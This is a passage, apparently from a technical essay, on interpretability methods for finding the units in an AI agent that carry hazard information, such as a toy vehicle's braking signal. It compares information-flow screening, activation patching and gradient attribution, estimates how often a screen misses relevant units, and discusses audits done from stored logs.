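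The flow calculation needs shortcuts because 2,000 units form almost 2 million pairs at every step. A researcher could test units singly and add pairs only where both units connect to the same target. This rule excludes no pairs in a fully connected layer, so the screen would probably miss some units like E and F. The shuffled labels matter because a 5% significance threshold would pass about 5,000 of the 100,000 sites by chance, five times as many as the shortlist contains.

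Writing down the threshold before collecting data stops the researcher from adjusting it to suit the results. Mechanistic Validity's *D — How to Choose an Instrument*, a checklist for claims about neural networks, requires this, along with at least two ways of removing a component. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* describes a more demanding pipeline. It starts with a registered prediction and a blind test on models held back for that purpose, followed by interventions of varying strength and then a check on unfamiliar data.

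The researcher should patch units in fresh episodes, because a unit may match the hazard label in the screening episodes by luck. Swapping its value between those episodes could then change the action for reasons that don't recur. The researcher should also test more than one fresh pair and report the spread of the effects as well as the average, because *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that the exact effect of a component varies a lot from one input to the next.

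In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), researchers used a probe to select neurons that distinguished AI-written text from human text in BERT, an older language model. They swapped the neurons' values between the two kinds of text in both directions, then repeated the test with 20 random sets of neurons of the same size, which is a useful control. However, they measured the effect as a change in a probe's classification, whereas a test on an agent should measure a change in the agent's action.

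Screening saves little work unless most of an agent's units have nothing to do with the hazard. In the toy vehicle, four of the six units carry message flow at step 1 and all six do from step 2, so the screen would keep 58 of the 60 sites.

### Estimating what the screen missed

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that patching a flagged unit shows whether it is a false positive, but finding every false negative requires patching all the units. Patching a random sample of the rejected units gives an estimate of how many false negatives there are.

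Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 shortlisted sites affect braking. The researcher also patches 3,000 of the 99,000 rejected sites and finds six with an effect. That is 0.2% of the sample, which suggests that the screen missed about 198 sites in total.

| | Effect on braking | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 400 | 600 |
| Rejected (estimated) | 198 | 98,802 |

The miss rate is 198 out of 598, or 33%, but this figure is very uncertain. The six finds in the sample are compatible with about 70 to 430 misses, which puts the rate between 15% and 52%. The false-alarm rate is 600 out of 99,402, or 0.6%, which looks excellent even though 60% of the shortlisted units were false alarms.

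A small sample of rejected sites can make the screen look more reliable than it is. If the researcher patched 300 rejected sites and found no effects, the 95% upper limit on the share of missed sites would still be about 1%, or nearly 1,000 sites. But patching 3,000 sites on all 100 pairs takes 300,000 runs, three times as many as patching the shortlist takes. Using ten pairs per rejected site cuts this to 30,000 runs, though it could miss weak or occasional effects. The whole procedure would then take 130,000 patched runs, 1.3% of the exhaustive total.

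The sample should include sites that narrowly missed the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues face a similar problem when choosing which gradient estimates to check. They rank the components by estimated effect, divide the ranking into equal groups and sample equally from each.

Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the rejected units together. If the units' effects roughly add up, comparing the runs that patch a unit with those that don't shows that unit's effect. The same data give an upper limit on the largest effect missed. The assumption that effects add up fails for E and F, because flipping both leaves the alarm correct.

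### The Mechanistic Validity proposal

Mechanistic Validity, the project behind the checklist, organises existing methods for evaluating claims about circuits in neural networks. According to the project, no single high score can validate such a claim. Its *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* proposes finding candidate connections from recordings and then confirming the most promising by intervention, much like the two-stage search above.

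A script named oCSE performs the first stage. According to that page, it estimates the directed information between all pairs of components and keeps the connections that recur in many random subsamples of the data. This removes connections that appear by chance, but not false ones created by a hidden common cause. If A were missing from the recordings, the false link from D to B would appear in every subsample.

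The project's pages disagree about what the script computes:

- *A07* describes conditional mutual information between a source and a target, given everything else that could influence the target.
- Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* gives a different formula, the average of the target's squared gradient with respect to the source times the source's variance. Its fallback is R², the share of the target's variance that a regression on the source explains.
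- Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* refers to measuring how perturbations to one component spread to later ones.
- Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* refers to how well natural variation in one component predicts variation in later ones.

These are different quantities, as the toy vehicle shows at step 2. The calculations in the table condition on all the other units, as an analyst would in a fully connected layer, and use a linear regression for R². They express E xor F as E + F − 2EF to give G a gradient.

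| Source and target | Connected? | Conditional mutual information (bits) | Squared gradient × variance | R² | Share of episodes in which flipping the source changes the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| D to B | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E to G | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient formula agrees with the wiring here, and the other two recording-based scores do not. But computing gradients requires the network's weights, so a script that used gradients would not be purely observational.

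The name oCSE is also confusing, because the pages expand it as "observational Causal Structure Evaluation", "Observational Circuit Structure Evaluation" and "Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation". Elsewhere, it stands for optimal causation entropy, an established algorithm. *CausationEntropy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026) presents a software package that implements it. The algorithm adds sources to a target one at a time, then removes any that the others make redundant, using 200 shuffles per test by default.

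Anyone who uses the Mechanistic Validity script should therefore read its code and report the formula. They would also need to use a different time variable, because *A07*, *C03* and *C07* all treat layer depth as time.

### Testing a cheap screen by intervention

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, screened attention heads in three language models and then intervened on them. The screen was simpler than a directed measure. Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on a single token in each of 2,000 examples, and grouped heads that tended to focus in the same examples. For each test, Xu set one group to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size.

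All four tests on two ordinary models passed, one of them weakly. In the clearest case, removing ten heads from OLMo 1B cut its next-word prediction accuracy on natural text from 27.8% to 10.4%. Removing random sets of ten heads did not cause a similar drop.

The fifth test used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. The screen's groups matched known types of attention head better than groups from any of ten random splits of the data, a statistically significant result. But removing the 22 heads selected by the screen reduced the model's average prediction error, and by more than removing random sets did, so these heads were, on balance, making predictions worse.

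Four passes out of five is encouraging, but Xu chose which group of heads to test by using existing labels of what the heads do. A researcher looking for hazard carriers would have no such labels for the units. The study also examined single predictions rather than memory across an agent's steps.

### Reading the combined results

Each site that the researcher has both measured and patched falls into one of four patterns.

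| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High flow, effect | The unit carries the hazard to the action, as A does, or the patch disrupted the network | Patch in a value from another hazard episode, which should leave the action unchanged |
| High flow, no effect | An unused copy (D), a backup, a value that the network soon overwrites (B at step 5), or information for another output (G) | Patch the unit together with its duplicates, and measure other outputs |
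| Low flow, effect | A gate such as the maintenance switch, a unit that is informative only with an unrecorded partner, too few episodes, or a disruptive patch | Swap values between episodes that differ only in the hazard, and recalculate the flow with other units that feed the same target |
| Neither | An irrelevant unit, or one whose effect a backup or an opposing influence hides | Patch pairs or groups |

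High flow with no effect from patching is the easiest pattern to misread. Mechanistic Validity attributes it to confounding in *A07* and to redundancy in *C08*. Both occur, and patching the unit together with its duplicates distinguishes the two, because patching a redundant unit changes the action only if its duplicates are patched too.

A researcher can also miss an effect because of the outcome they measure. When Xu removed nine heads from Pythia 1B, the model's score for the correct next word fell from 12.19 to 9.19, but its average prediction error barely rose. Xu suggests that later layers partly compensated for the missing heads. Similarly, a robot may still brake after a patch, but with a much weaker preference for braking. A researcher could detect this by recording the score for braking as well as the final choice.

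When neither flow nor an effect appears, extra runs are more useful for a few joint patches than for more single ones, given what Kadu and colleagues found about interactions.

### The case for screening with gradients

Attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, is a strong alternative to directed measures, but the argument that those measures reduce compute compares them only with ordinary patching. Kramár and colleagues score every unit at every token with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. For 100 pairs of episodes, that would be 200 forward and 100 backward passes, however many units there are. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same reduction for connections, where gradients replace one run per connection with a small, fixed number of passes.

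Recording those 100 pairs for a directed measure already takes the 200 forward passes, so the observational screen saves only 100 backward passes. That saving is small compared with the 100,000 patches the procedure then runs on the shortlist. The screen also requires estimating flow, which can take considerable work.

Gradients also come closer to what the researcher wants to know, because they estimate a unit's effect on the action, whereas flow measures the information the unit holds. In a trained version of the vehicle, message flow would rank A and D equally, but a gradient screen would score D at zero if D had no connection to B.

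Gradient screens still miss some important units. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found an attention head that ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by its gradient estimate, so a shortlist of the top 20 heads by gradient would have left it out.

Kramár and colleagues attribute many such misses to attention weights that barely respond to small changes, and others to direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises the braking score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through other units, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

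Recalculating the attention weights exactly corrects the attention problem and takes less computing than two forward passes. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates addresses cancellation. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, screening with gradients and then patching the top units found the most important ones with less computing than every alternative tested, though the tests did not include directed measures.

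Gradients are probably the better first screen when weights are available and gradients can reach the action. A directed measure is still useful to accident investigators when an agent retained information about a hazard but ignored it. The units that held the information may have no effect on the action, so a gradient screen would miss them, but message-specific flow could find them.

### Where recordings keep an advantage

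Gradients can't pass through most tools and environments, because the software can't differentiate the result of a web search, a database query or a physical collision with respect to the agent's activations. The researcher can hold the recorded actions and observations fixed and calculate gradients within the network, but this leaves out any hazard information that travels through the agent's position or a tool's output. A directed measure can include the position or output as another time series. Exact patching also works if the researcher can rerun the tool or environment.

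Sometimes nobody can patch an agent safely or repeat its original run. A robot in a working warehouse might hit someone if a patch removed its memory of a hazard, and a website may have changed since an agent used it. Venkatesh and colleagues developed their pruning test with brain circuits in mind, because surgeons already implant electrodes in patients with conditions such as depression. Each intervention in the brain places a heavy burden on the patient, so even a modest improvement in choosing targets would be valuable.

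Granger causality can also be used on stored logs because, as Mechanistic Validity notes in *C07*, it applies to any recorded activation trace. An outside auditor who has recordings but no weights cannot patch the network or calculate its gradients. If the company also supplies the weights and the recorded inputs, the auditor can do both for the network itself, even when the original environment is gone.

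The logs have to contain activations, since a transcript shows only what the agent read and wrote. They also have to cover many comparable episodes, with and without the hazard. The log of a single accident contains one value for each unit at each step, which is not enough to estimate any of the probabilities that a directed measure uses.
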